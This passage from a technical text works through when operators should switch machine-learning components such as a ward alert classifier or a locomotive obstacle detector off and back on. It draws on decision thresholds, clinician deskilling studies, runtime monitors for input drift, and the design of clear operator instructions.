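Hospitals also differ in how much they lose by switching off. Some use a learned program during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, the rate rose by 4 percentage points at sites that received such a program and fell slightly at the others, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a news item from the American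 Gastroenterological Association. If the program caused that rise, a site that switched it off would lose a detection in about one examination in 25. But *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Nehme and colleagues in which doctors chose when to turn such a program on. They used it in 52.1% of examinations and the detection rate did not improve, so a hospital like that would lose little by switching off.

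### The cost of the change

Switching takes effort and can itself cause harm. Staff who have relied on alerts for months may overlook a case in their first days without them, and somebody has to tell every team that the silence no longer means anything. If K is the cost of switching off and later back on, and T is the length of the shift in thousands of patient-days, switching off pays when

T · (L_on − L_off) > K

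Suppose the ward has 25 patients, so 1,000 patient-days take 40 days. Switching off after the shift then saves 230 / 40 = 5.75 units a day. If K is 50 units, the same as one miss, the ward needs almost nine days to make up for that loss. If the laboratory has promised to fix the analyser within three days, the ward should leave the classifier on and warn the staff about the false alerts.

### Acting on an uncertain alarm

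So far the operator has known whether a shift has occurred. Usually there is only a probability, p. Leaving aside the cost of the change, the classifier's loss is 550 if there has been a shift and 230 if there has not, and the loss with the classifier off is 320 either way. Switching off therefore gains 230 units with probability p and loses 90 with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile when

p > 90 / (90 + 230) ≈ 0.28

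The reasoning comes from Pauker and Kassirer (1980), whose *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* derived the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient without further tests. Treating a healthy patient corresponds to switching off a classifier that is working properly.

Suppose a runtime monitor checks the ward's data every week. Shifts are present in 5% of weeks. The monitor raises an alarm in 80% of weeks with a shift and 10% of weeks without one. In 1,000 weeks, the 50 with a shift produce 40 alarms and the 950 without one produce 95. A shift is therefore present in 40 of the 135 weeks with an alarm, a probability of 0.30, which is just high enough to justify switching the classifier off. If the monitor raised false alarms in 20% of weeks without a shift, there would be 190 of them, and the probability of a shift after an alarm would be 40 / 230,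 or 0.17. The operator should then leave the classifier on, even though the monitor would catch just as many shifts.

In the first case, where the probability is 0.30, switching off saves only about 5 units per 1,000 patient-days on average. If the change itself loses 50 units, the ward would need more than 400 days to recover them. A sensible operator would therefore check some recent alerts after such an alarm before switching off. Pauker and Kassirer provide for this with a second, lower threshold, above which testing is worthwhile. Another alarm from the weaker monitor would raise the probability from 0.17 to 0.46, but only if the two alarms were independent, and alarms from two weekly checks that share most of their data are not.

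The starting probability need not stay at 5%. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026), an article about when to retrain forecasting models, recommends raising it around known disruptions and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods. In the week after the laboratory installs its analyser, the operator might reasonably start at 20%. An alarm from the weaker monitor then raises the probability to 50%, well above the threshold.

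Katz's rule is to retrain when the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of retraining needlessly divided by the cost of keeping a stale model. This gives the same threshold as the ward's if the operator measures both costs relative to a classifier that works normally. Working without the classifier adds 320 − 230 = 90, and keeping a shifted one adds 550 − 230 = 320, so the ratio is again 0.28. An easy mistake is to divide by 230 instead, which gives a threshold of 0.39 and would lead the operator to wrongly ignore the first monitor's alarm.

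Katz also suggests halving and doubling the assumed losses to see whether the decision changes. On the ward it does, because the threshold falls to 0.06 if a miss counts as a loss of 25 units and rises to 0.57 if it counts as 100. Disagreement among the managers about how large a loss to assign to a miss can therefore matter more than the difference between a good monitor and a mediocre one. The managers should settle this before the first alarm, because a nurse in charge at night can't settle it for them.

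### Loss of skill in the fallback

When a component works well for a long time, switching it off can become less useful because staff lose practice working without it. The ward's figures assume that staff without alerts still miss only 6 cases in 20, but after several years with the classifier they may miss more. If they miss 8, the loss with the classifier off rises from 320 to 420. Switching off is still better if the shift is certain, but the shifted classifier now prevents three misses for its 280 extra false alerts, so the two options break even when a miss counts as much as about 93 false alerts, down from 280. The probability of a shift above which switching off is better rises from 0.28 to 0.59. If an alarm leaves that probability at 0.30, the classifier should now stay on.

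Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such an effect at four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-marking program at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the equipment turned the program on or off according to the date, so the doctors regularly worked without it but did not choose when. The researchers compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the program. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

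Before they had the program, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After they got it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%) on days when they worked without it. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. On days with the program, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations. This rate is higher than on days without it and lower than before they had it, although chance could explain the difference from the earlier period.

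A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a relative loss of about a fifth. If the ward's staff detected a fifth fewer cases, they would find 11 instead of 14 and miss 9, one more than in the calculation above. The break-even weight of a miss would then be 70.

The study cannot show that the program caused the decline, because other things changed between the two periods it compares. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI whose comments appear in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), thought the heavier workload might have lowered detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. The decline was also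 largest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, so some of it could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Either way, the result is the same for a patient examined on the day somebody switches the program off. But a reminder to search the whole picture might restore a habit at once, while a lost skill takes practice to regain.

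In a published reply also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling practice with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation. Budzyń and colleagues replied to their critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

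If the ward's staff practised without the classifier on real patients one normal day in ten, the loss would rise by about 9 units per 1,000 patient-days. If shifts are present 5% of the time and practice keeps the unaided misses at 6 instead of 8, it prevents 100 units of loss per 1,000 patient-days during a shift, or 5 on average. One day in ten is therefore too often, because it adds more loss than it prevents. At one day in twenty, the benefit would slightly exceed the added loss. Practising in simulation would avoid the harm to patients altogether.

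Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who together performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a polyp-marking program. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, then 39.5%, then 36.3%. Some of these seven did few examinations in the last period, and once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, there was almost no change from the first period to the last. The results are too imprecise to rule out a modest loss.

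Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once the program is gone. That would be a problem for an off switch, because an operator who turns a component off needs the fallback to work the same day. The Norwegian averages cover months of work and could hide a poor first week. However, a study by Okumura and colleagues weakens this explanation. It followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies, some with a program and some without, over the same three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without the program, and those with low rates showed no significant change. Ordinary experience over three years could still have masked some loss.

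For beginners the effect may even be the opposite. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had trained with a polyp-marking program and three who had trained without one. They looked at each doctor's first 1,000 independent examinations, all done without the program. The doctors who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others found them in 30.3%. With three doctors in each group, differences in individual talent could explain the gap.

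None of these studies gives the ward a number it can simply adopt. The ward has to measure whether its staff miss 6 cases or 8 without alerts, and the separate audits that van de Sande and colleagues recommend would do this.

### Switching back on

Reversing the rule for switching off, so that the operator restores the classifier once the probability of a shift falls below 0.28, can lead to repeated switching. After an alarm from the better monitor, the probability is 0.30, and the operator switches the classifier off. One quiet week lowers the probability to 0.09, so the operator switches the classifier back on. Another alarm raises the probability to 0.43, and the operator switches it off again. Each change burdens the ward, and the staff learn to ignore announcements about the classifier.

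A gap between the two thresholds prevents this, as it does for the locomotive's guard. If the ward restores the classifier only when the probability of a shift is below 0.05, it must wait for two quiet weeks in a row after an ordinary alarm, or four if a review of cases has already confirmed the shift and put the probability at 0.95.

Weeks without an alarm are still poor evidence by themselves, because a monitor that misses one shift in five may miss the same shift every week for the same reason. The ward therefore needs a separate test of the classifier's answers, such as a shadow-mode trial on current patients. Nguyen and colleagues also list shadow deployment among the possible responses to an alarm.

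How long the trial must last depends on the assurance that the ward wants. If the true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below e, the operator needs enough cases to make this chance no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

For an error rate of 1%, n is 299. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, explains a shortcut that medical statisticians use, the rule of three. If no harmful event occurs in n patients, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. Three hundred error-free cases therefore support a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. The shortcut works only at 95% confidence. For pilot studies that need another level, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*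 recommends a more flexible formula. At 99% confidence, the calculation above gives 459 cases. A single error in the trial raises the requirement at 95% confidence to 473 cases.

The rule applies to subgroups too, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety. If 60 of the 300 patients are over 80, the trial shows only that the error rate for them is below about 5%. The cases also have to be separate and come from current conditions. The locomotive's driver would learn very little from 300 video frames of the same signal on a clear afternoon.

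*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events do not prove a treatment harmless, and asks how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to a shadow trial. The ward's unaided staff miss 6 cases in 20, and if the classifier misses the same patients, the log shows no error, so somebody has to compare the log with the final diagnoses later.

A trial of 300 real cases would be impractical on the ward, because with 25 patients and 20 cases per 1,000 patient-days it would take 600 days. The classifier would also fail it, since it misses 3 cases in 20 even in normal conditions. A more realistic aim is to show that the miss rate is near its normal 15% and not still at 25%, which takes roughly 100 real cases, or 200 days. Even so, a strict test can do more harm than the fault it is meant to detect. If the shift has in fact passed, the ward loses 2.25 units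 for each day the classifier is off, so a 200-day trial would lose 450 units, as much as nine misses.

The ward can check the rate of false alerts much sooner than the rate of misses. It would expect about 14 false alerts in a normal week and more than 50 if the shift persists, so one or two weeks in shadow mode should be enough to tell which is happening. To check for misses, the hospital can run the classifier on stored records of confirmed cases from several wards, provided the records come from the new analyser. If both results are good, the ward can switch the classifier on and keep checking it closely.

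A decision to switch the classifier off should also have a review date. Without one, a temporary measure can become permanent because people forget it, as with the altitude warning at Guam, a conventional program that was still inhibited when an airliner crashed there in 1997. On the review date, the person in charge should either renew the decision and give a reason, or start a shadow trial. If nobody responds, the classifier should stay off, because a missed date doesn't show that the analyser has been fixed, and the reminder should go to someone more senior.

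## Signals that should prompt the operator

The rules for switching a component off and back on both depend on how likely it is that conditions have changed. Operators judge this partly from a runtime monitor, a program that checks the component's inputs, internal states or outputs during operation for signs of unreliability. Other signs come from ordinary instruments, staff and, after a delay, the true outcomes. Early signals mostly show that conditions have changed, while evidence that the component is making more errors usually takes longer to arrive.

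### Three kinds of runtime monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they observe. An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the system is in the circumstances it was designed for. It usually applies fixed rules to readings from other sensors, and engineers can verify and certify those rules. The shunting locomotive's monitor, for example, compares the reading from a visibility meter with a limit of 80 metres. An out-of-distribution monitor compares each input with the training data and rejects, for example, a picture darker than almost all those in the data. An out-of-model-scope monitor examines how the component handles the input. Warning signs include unusual values inside the network, low confidence, and a wagon that disappears from the detections for one frame and then returns.

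Researchers often use the name "out-of-distribution" both for monitors that examine only a model's input and for those that also read its internal values. Dario and colleagues restrict it to the input-only monitors, because an unusual internal value can come either from an unusual picture or from a misreading of an ordinary one. A driver can respond to unusual pictures by wiping the lens or waiting for the fog to lift, but somebody has to repair or replace a classifier that misreads ordinary pictures.

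### A test on runway images

To test the three kinds together, Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector to find the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. About 36% of the 12,212 synthetic training images fell outside the operating conditions. The researchers removed these and tested the detector on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The detector was wrong on about 20% of the test images by a strict standard that required its box to closely match the true runway.

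The operating-conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within a permitted landing cone, whose limits included a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of up to 10 degrees either way. It could not check the weather because the images came with no weather data. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are), and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training data. For the out-of-model-scope monitor, the researchers recorded the values in the network's last layer during correct detections and enclosed them in boxes. The monitor rejected later detections whose values fell outside the boxes.

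The table gives the results per 1,000 images. The last column, calculated from these results, gives the number of errors a program would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
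| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, but about three quarters of the results they rejected were correct. The first two did only slightly better than chance, while the out-of-model-scope monitor did almost twice as well as chance. The detector was wrong on 17.7% of the 592 images that all three accepted, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little of the system's output available for safety-critical use.

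An operating-conditions rule can still be useful because it keeps the detector out of situations its makers did not prepare it for, even if the detector would work in some of them. But an operator should not treat a single rejection as evidence of an error.

An operator who can switch a component off cares more about whether the whole image stream has degraded. In a second test relevant to this, the researchers added fog, noise, blur and other faults to the same images at three strengths. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19% of the clean images, 40% in light fog, 79% in medium fog and 95% in heavy fog. The detector's error rate rose much less, from 20% on clean images to 24%, 26% and 29%. An operator who switched the detector off in heavy fog because the monitor was rejecting nearly everything would have lost a component that was still right on about 71% of images.

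The same monitor failed in the opposite way on images with a blur like frosted glass. At medium strength, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, almost twice the normal rate, but the monitor rejected 19%, the same share as for clean images. This kind of blur evidently changed the four properties too little to affect the monitor's rejection rate. The out-of-model-scope monitor's rejections rose from 11% to 17%, which an operator might have noticed over a few hundred images.

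### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing batches of inputs with the training data. Engineers store statistics about each category of the training data before a classifier goes into service. In operation, a program collects recent inputs in a buffer until it has enough to compare, then measures how far they are from the stored statistics. The system carries on if the distance is small, and otherwise switches to another method or notifies a person. A self-driving car, for instance, could ask the driver to take over. The person therefore has no role while the buffer fills, and is involved only when the estimated accuracy is low.

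Aslansefat and colleagues compared several ways of measuring the distance and found the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance the most effective overall. For a single property such as brightness, it is

D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_recent(x)|

where F(x) is the share of images whose brightness is x or less. Suppose 10% of the locomotive's 10,000 training images fall below a certain brightness, but 45 of the last 100 images do. At that brightness the two shares differ by 0.35, so D is at least 0.35. It could be larger if the shares differ more at some other brightness.

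Two random samples from the same source also differ a little, so the alarm level has to allow for chance. A standard statistical test puts the level for n training images and m recent ones at

1.36 · √((n + m) / (n · m))

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 0.14, and 0.35 is far above it. At this level, chance alone causes an alarm in 5% of checks. A program that checks every ten minutes makes 48 checks in an eight-hour shift, so it would raise two or three false alarms per shift. Raising the level to 0.20 reduces false alarms to about one in every thirty shifts, and a distance of 0.35 would still trigger an alarm.

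The test assumes that the images are independent. At ten frames a second, 100 images cover ten seconds, and a locomotive that spends four of those seconds under a bridge will produce about 45 dark ones. If the 100 frames contain only as much information as ten independent images, the alarm level should be above 0.4, and a distance of 0.35 should no longer trigger an alarm. The program could instead keep one frame every ten seconds, but it would then need 17 minutes to fill the buffer, and fog can arrive faster than that. A batch comparison suits slow changes, such as a lens that gets dirtier over several days, and a visibility meter is better for fog.

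Even a correct alarm shows only that the pictures are darker, because the calculation of D doesn't use the correct answers. Suppose obstacles are equally common in bright and dark pictures, and the classifier misses 5% of them in bright ones. If it misses 6% in dark ones, the shift to darker pictures raises its overall miss rate from 5.1% to about 5.5%. If it misses 40% in dark ones, the rate rises from 8.5% to about 21%. D is 0.35 in both cases. Errors can also increase while D stays near zero. This happens in the hospital example, where the inputs stay the same but a better treatment changes what they predict.

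Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that some classifiers tolerate a shift, which makes the distance less informative. Their results also show that accuracy estimates based on a distance can be much too high. On one artificial dataset, the method overestimated accuracy most for the weakest of five classifiers, a simple linear one. That classifier was right 59% of the time on average and 51% in the worst round of testing, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gave an estimate of 77%, and one of the other measures gave 99%. For the four better classifiers on the same data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimates were within about seven percentage points of the accuracy in the worst round.

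### Monitors trained on degraded data

Engineers can train a monitor to link degraded pictures to poor performance. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in seven steps. Engineers identify what could degrade the inputs, make degraded copies of a dataset, measure the component's accuracy on each copy, and label the copies by the level of safety that accuracy allows. They then prepare the labelled data, train the monitor, a second model, to predict the label from a picture, and test it.

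The researchers tried this on a classifier for speed-limit signs that was right on 98% of 4,110 clear images. They added haze and blur to the images. Their haze formula was a simpler version of the fog formula that Chaar and Weidl used, and it gave every pixel the same share of haze whatever its distance. Combining five strengths of haze with five of blur gave 25 versions of the dataset, or 102,750 images.

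They then set three accuracy bands. At 70% or more, the car drives normally. Between 40% and 70%, it drives with a lower top speed, which gives it more time to collect pictures of each sign. Below 40%, it hands control to a person or stops. Fifteen of the 25 versions fell in the top band, seven in the middle one and three in the lowest. The finished monitor put 92% of the test images in the right band. A program that always chose "drive normally" would have been right about 60% of the time.

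The result is promising, but the test was easy. The test images had the same types of haze and blur as the training images, at the same strengths. Since the researchers shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test sets, the monitor had probably also been trained on other degraded copies of the same photographs. Snow on a sign or a cracked lens might produce images unlike any in the training data. Each label also describes a whole version of the dataset, so the monitor estimates how well the classifier performs in such conditions and cannot detect whether the classifier has misread the current sign.

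The main advantage for an operator is that each band comes with an action. But the bands in the test are only illustrations, and a car that misreads three speed signs in ten is probably not fit for normal driving. Vardal and colleagues say the limits should come from a safety analysis of the whole system. They also warn that a badly chosen limit can produce so many false alarms that people ignore the monitor or turn it off.

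### Signals that need no monitor

According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry publications, many monitors measure changes in the data because the right answers are often unavailable during operation. Engineers use these changes as a stand-in for lost accuracy. Operators can also use simpler evidence, some of which reflects errors more directly.

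The clearest signal is a sensor fault. If the camera sends no new picture for a second, or keeps sending the same one, the classifier's output cannot reflect the current track, and the driver doesn't need a probability estimate to know that. Missing values and wrong formats, which Naveed and colleagues list among the common causes of bad predictions, are similar faults in a hospital's data. A simple program can check for all of these faults.

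Disagreement with a second source gives a minimum for the number of errors. If the camera and a radar answer the same yes-or-no question and disagree in a share d of cases, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so

e_camera + e_radar ≥ d

where e is each source's error rate. If disagreement rises from 2% to 12%, at least one of the two must be wrong at least 6% of the time. The number does not identify which one, and the driver may have to look out of the window. Nor does agreement prove that both are right, because two cameras in the same fog can miss the same wagon.

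A jump in the number of alerts is easy to measure. The hypothetical hospital ward normally gets 17 real and 80 false alerts per 1,000 patient-days, or about 17 alerts a week for its 25 patients. After the laboratory's new analyser shifts the readings, it gets about 55 a week. If alerts arrive independently, a normal week would have 30 or more only about once in seven years, so a limit of 30 separates normal weeks from shifted ones very well. If shifts are present in 5% of weeks, a week with 30 or more alerts raises the probability of a shift to about 95%, far above the 28% at which switching off became worthwhile for the ward.

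That calculation leaves out the possibility that a real outbreak of infection is causing the extra alerts, in which case the ward needs the classifier more than ever. Staff at several US hospitals faced this kind of ambiguity when sepsis alerts rose early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Before switching the classifier off, the ward should check whether doctors are also confirming more infections.

The alert count is also nearly useless for detecting misses. If the classifier began to miss 11 of 20 cases instead of 3, the ward's weekly alerts would fall from 17 to between 15 and 16, and nobody would notice. Staff complaints have the same bias, because a nurse may complain after answering six false alerts in a night, but a missed case produces no alert to report. Naveed and colleagues class both user feedback and regular inspection by engineers as manual monitoring. Inspection can correct part of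 the bias if it includes a sample of patients for whom the classifier gave no alert.

True outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they arrive late. Suppose the ward needs two weeks of alerts to measure the rate of false ones, and a final diagnosis takes another ten days. By then the shifted classifier has been on for 24 days at an extra loss of 5.75 units a day, or 138 units, nearly as much as three missed cases. A running seven-day count of alerts would probably have passed 30 on the third day. The diagnoses can still help check whether an earlier alarm was right, but they can mislead. If staff treat a patient promptly after an alert, the infection may never develop far enough for a laboratory to confirm it, and the records will then show a helpful alert as a false one.

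### What monitors add to the whole system

A monitor can be good at finding errors and still do little for safety. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) found this in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* with a system that chooses where a drone should land in an emergency. A learned model labels the roads, buildings, trees and other parts of an image from the drone's camera, and the system ranks possible landing areas. A monitor then accepts or rejects each area in turn. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

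The researchers gave each landing area a hazard score from 0 to 1, with 1 for any area that contained a road, building or vehicle. On 70 clear pictures, the learned model reduced the average hazard by 0.502 compared with the parachute. A monitor that rechecked each candidate area at full resolution reduced it by a further 0.144.

Adding two more checks made the monitor stricter and often made the landing worse. In a test with displaced pixels, which imitate a camera fault, the full-resolution monitor alone rejected 70% of the unsafe areas and 14% of the safe ones. It reduced the hazard by 0.134 and took about 2 seconds per picture. With all three checks, the monitor rejected 82% of the unsafe areas but also 27% of the safe ones. It reduced the hazard by only 0.053 and took 42 seconds per picture. Each time the monitor rejects a safe area, the drone has to use another area or the parachute,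 and either may be more dangerous. An operator who switches off a component too readily runs the same risk if the fallback is poor.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures for judging monitors this way, which the runway study later used. Safety gain is the hazard a monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost because of the monitor. In one test, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with various faults in the camera image. Their monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if detections appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

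The monitor caught about three quarters of the detection errors and raised needless alarms in only 6.5% of frames. Over full simulated runs, it prevented half of the accidents, but availability fell by 80%. Much of the difference between the per-frame and full-run results comes from how the simulation worked. Each run lasted 220 frames, and the car stopped permanently at the first alarm. If needless alarms occurred independently in 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 frames on average.

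Real cars can start again, so the 80% figure is not a forecast for traffic. The test does show why an operator should rarely act on one alarm. A rule could instead require alarms in three of the last five frames. If needless alarms occurred independently in 6.5% of frames, only about 0.25% of five-frame groups would meet this rule by chance. Alarms in neighbouring frames usually have a common cause, so the real improvement would be smaller. The rule also adds a delay of a few frames, which is harmless when the driver is deciding whether to keep using a classifier but may be too long when a pedestrian is already in the road.

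### Why the conditions are hard to specify

Somebody has to decide what a monitor should measure and where its limits lie before it can help. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners who work on critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Five reported difficulty defining measures, goals and limits for a monitor. They were particularly unsure how a model's confidence related to whether it was right. One of them, a functional safety manager, said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

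Part of the difficulty was that four interviewees could see only the model's inputs and outputs, and one explained that the supplier did not want to reveal the details. An engineer who cannot see inside a model cannot monitor its internal values or work out how it is likely to fail. Others mentioned the limited computing power in a car, and one said that a second check on detections reduced the number of correct ones. Ten interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, but they suggest that an operator's instructions may be vague because the engineers never had a precise limit to pass on.

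Heyn and colleagues recommend relating a classifier's confidence to its measured performance before using confidence in a monitor. For the locomotive, engineers would collect pictures with known answers, group them by the classifier's confidence and count the errors in each group. If the classifier is wrong on 4% of pictures with a confidence above 0.9 and on 30% of those between 0.6 and 0.7, the driver can treat a fall in average confidence as a sign that errors have become more frequent. The engineers would have to repeat the count for fog and darkness, because the classifier's confidence can stay high while its errors increase.

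Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that testing of this kind has limits. A threshold that comes from tests is evidence of how the system behaved in them, not a formal guarantee. Some conditions also cannot be monitored in time, because they depend on hidden physical states or future events, or because checking them takes too long. A locomotive may be unable to measure how slippery the rails are until it brakes. Designers must then allow for the worst case, for example by setting a lower speed limit in wet weather.

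### From a signal to an instruction

Designers can start from the developers' assumptions when choosing which conditions should prompt the operator. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires a way to check key assumptions about the system and its surroundings throughout operation, and a way to reduce the risk if one fails. It stresses that developers must recognise and record these assumptions. For instance, if they trained and tested a classifier only in good light, its safety depends on the assumption that the light will be good.

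Hawkins and colleagues also call for a log of erroneous behaviour, in which developers record the wrong inputs and outputs they expect so that they can plan a response to each. In one of their examples, a pedestrian behind another object disappears from the detections for a few frames. The system can ignore a gap that short because people do not vanish, but a longer gap would be a reason to distrust the detector. For the locomotive's obstacle classifier, the recorded assumptions might be daylight, a clean lens, a speed of at most 5 metres per second and a minimum visibility, and each needs a sensor or a person to check it.

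Another example in the guidance is almost a complete instruction. The developers of a self-driving car assume that it will use its pedestrian detector only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver if the level falls below a defined value. The instruction includes a condition, a threshold and an action but no time limit, so the people involved cannot tell whether the handover may take two seconds or two minutes.

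The time limit depends on how quickly harm can occur. Suppose the yard has marker posts along the track, and the driver must act when the post 100 metres ahead disappears in fog. An obstacle may then become visible only at a little under 100 metres. At 5 metres per second the locomotive needs 25 metres to stop, which leaves 75 metres, or 15 seconds. The conventional detector takes 2 seconds to start, so the driver has 13 seconds to operate the switch, and a 10-second limit leaves 3 seconds in reserve. On the ward, a delay of one eight-hour shift leads to a loss of about 2 units, while waiting up to a week for the next meeting could lead to a loss of 40.

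The table puts several signals into this form.

| Condition | Threshold | Time limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog in the yard | The driver cannot see the marker post 100 metres ahead | 10 seconds | Slow to 4 metres per second and switch the obstacle classifier off |
| Camera fault | No new picture for 1 second | At once | Brake, then switch the classifier off |
| Darker pictures than in training | A distance above 0.20 in two separate batches of 100 images | 30 minutes | Stop at the next safe place and compare the detections with the view from the cab |
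| More alerts on the ward | 30 or more in a week, with no rise in confirmed infections | End of the shift | Switch the classifier off and tell every team |

The third instruction requires only a check because darker pictures are weak evidence of errors. If the driver then sees a wagon that the classifier does not report, a further instruction should require the driver to switch the classifier off. The first instruction needs no display, so the driver can follow it even if the visibility meter has failed. A marker post is also easier to judge by than a phrase such as "poor visibility", which one driver may apply at 200 metres and another at 50.

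An instruction should also specify who acts and what that person does if the action fails. On the ward, the nurse in charge may find that only the hospital's IT department can turn the classifier off. If the department does not answer before the end of the shift, the nurse can tell the staff to disregard the alerts and check patients at fixed intervals, and can record when this began.

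## Laboratory evidence on how operators choose

Even when an instruction is clear, the person who must carry it out may act late, without good reason or not at all. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley described two ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops checking it or accepts a wrong answer. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the real condition is. Most of the hypothetical ward's alerts, for example, are false even in normal conditions. Trust, workload and risk also influence whether people use automation, but these factors interact, and people differ so much that their choices are hard to predict.

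*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives real examples of operators relying too much and too little on automation. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. These examples involve conventional automation, as do most of the laboratory experiments on switching.

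### What good use of a switch would look like

An operator uses a switch well by keeping the component on when it performs better than the fallback and off when it performs worse. Suppose researchers put the locomotive's driver in a simulator and repeatedly ask whether there is a wagon on the track. The classifier is right 90% of the time with a clean lens and 50% of the time with a dirty one. The driver looks out of the cab window and is right 75% of the time, whether or not the lens is clean. The lens is dirty in half of the trials, and when the classifier is on, its answer counts instead of the driver's.

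| How the driver uses the switch | Clean lens | Dirty lens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Always off | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Off only when the lens is dirty | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| On or off at random | 82.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |

If the driver picks the better setting in the same share q of each kind of trial, the average is 62.5 + 20q per cent. This is above 75 per cent only if q is more than 0.625, so a driver who chooses correctly less often would do better with no classifier.

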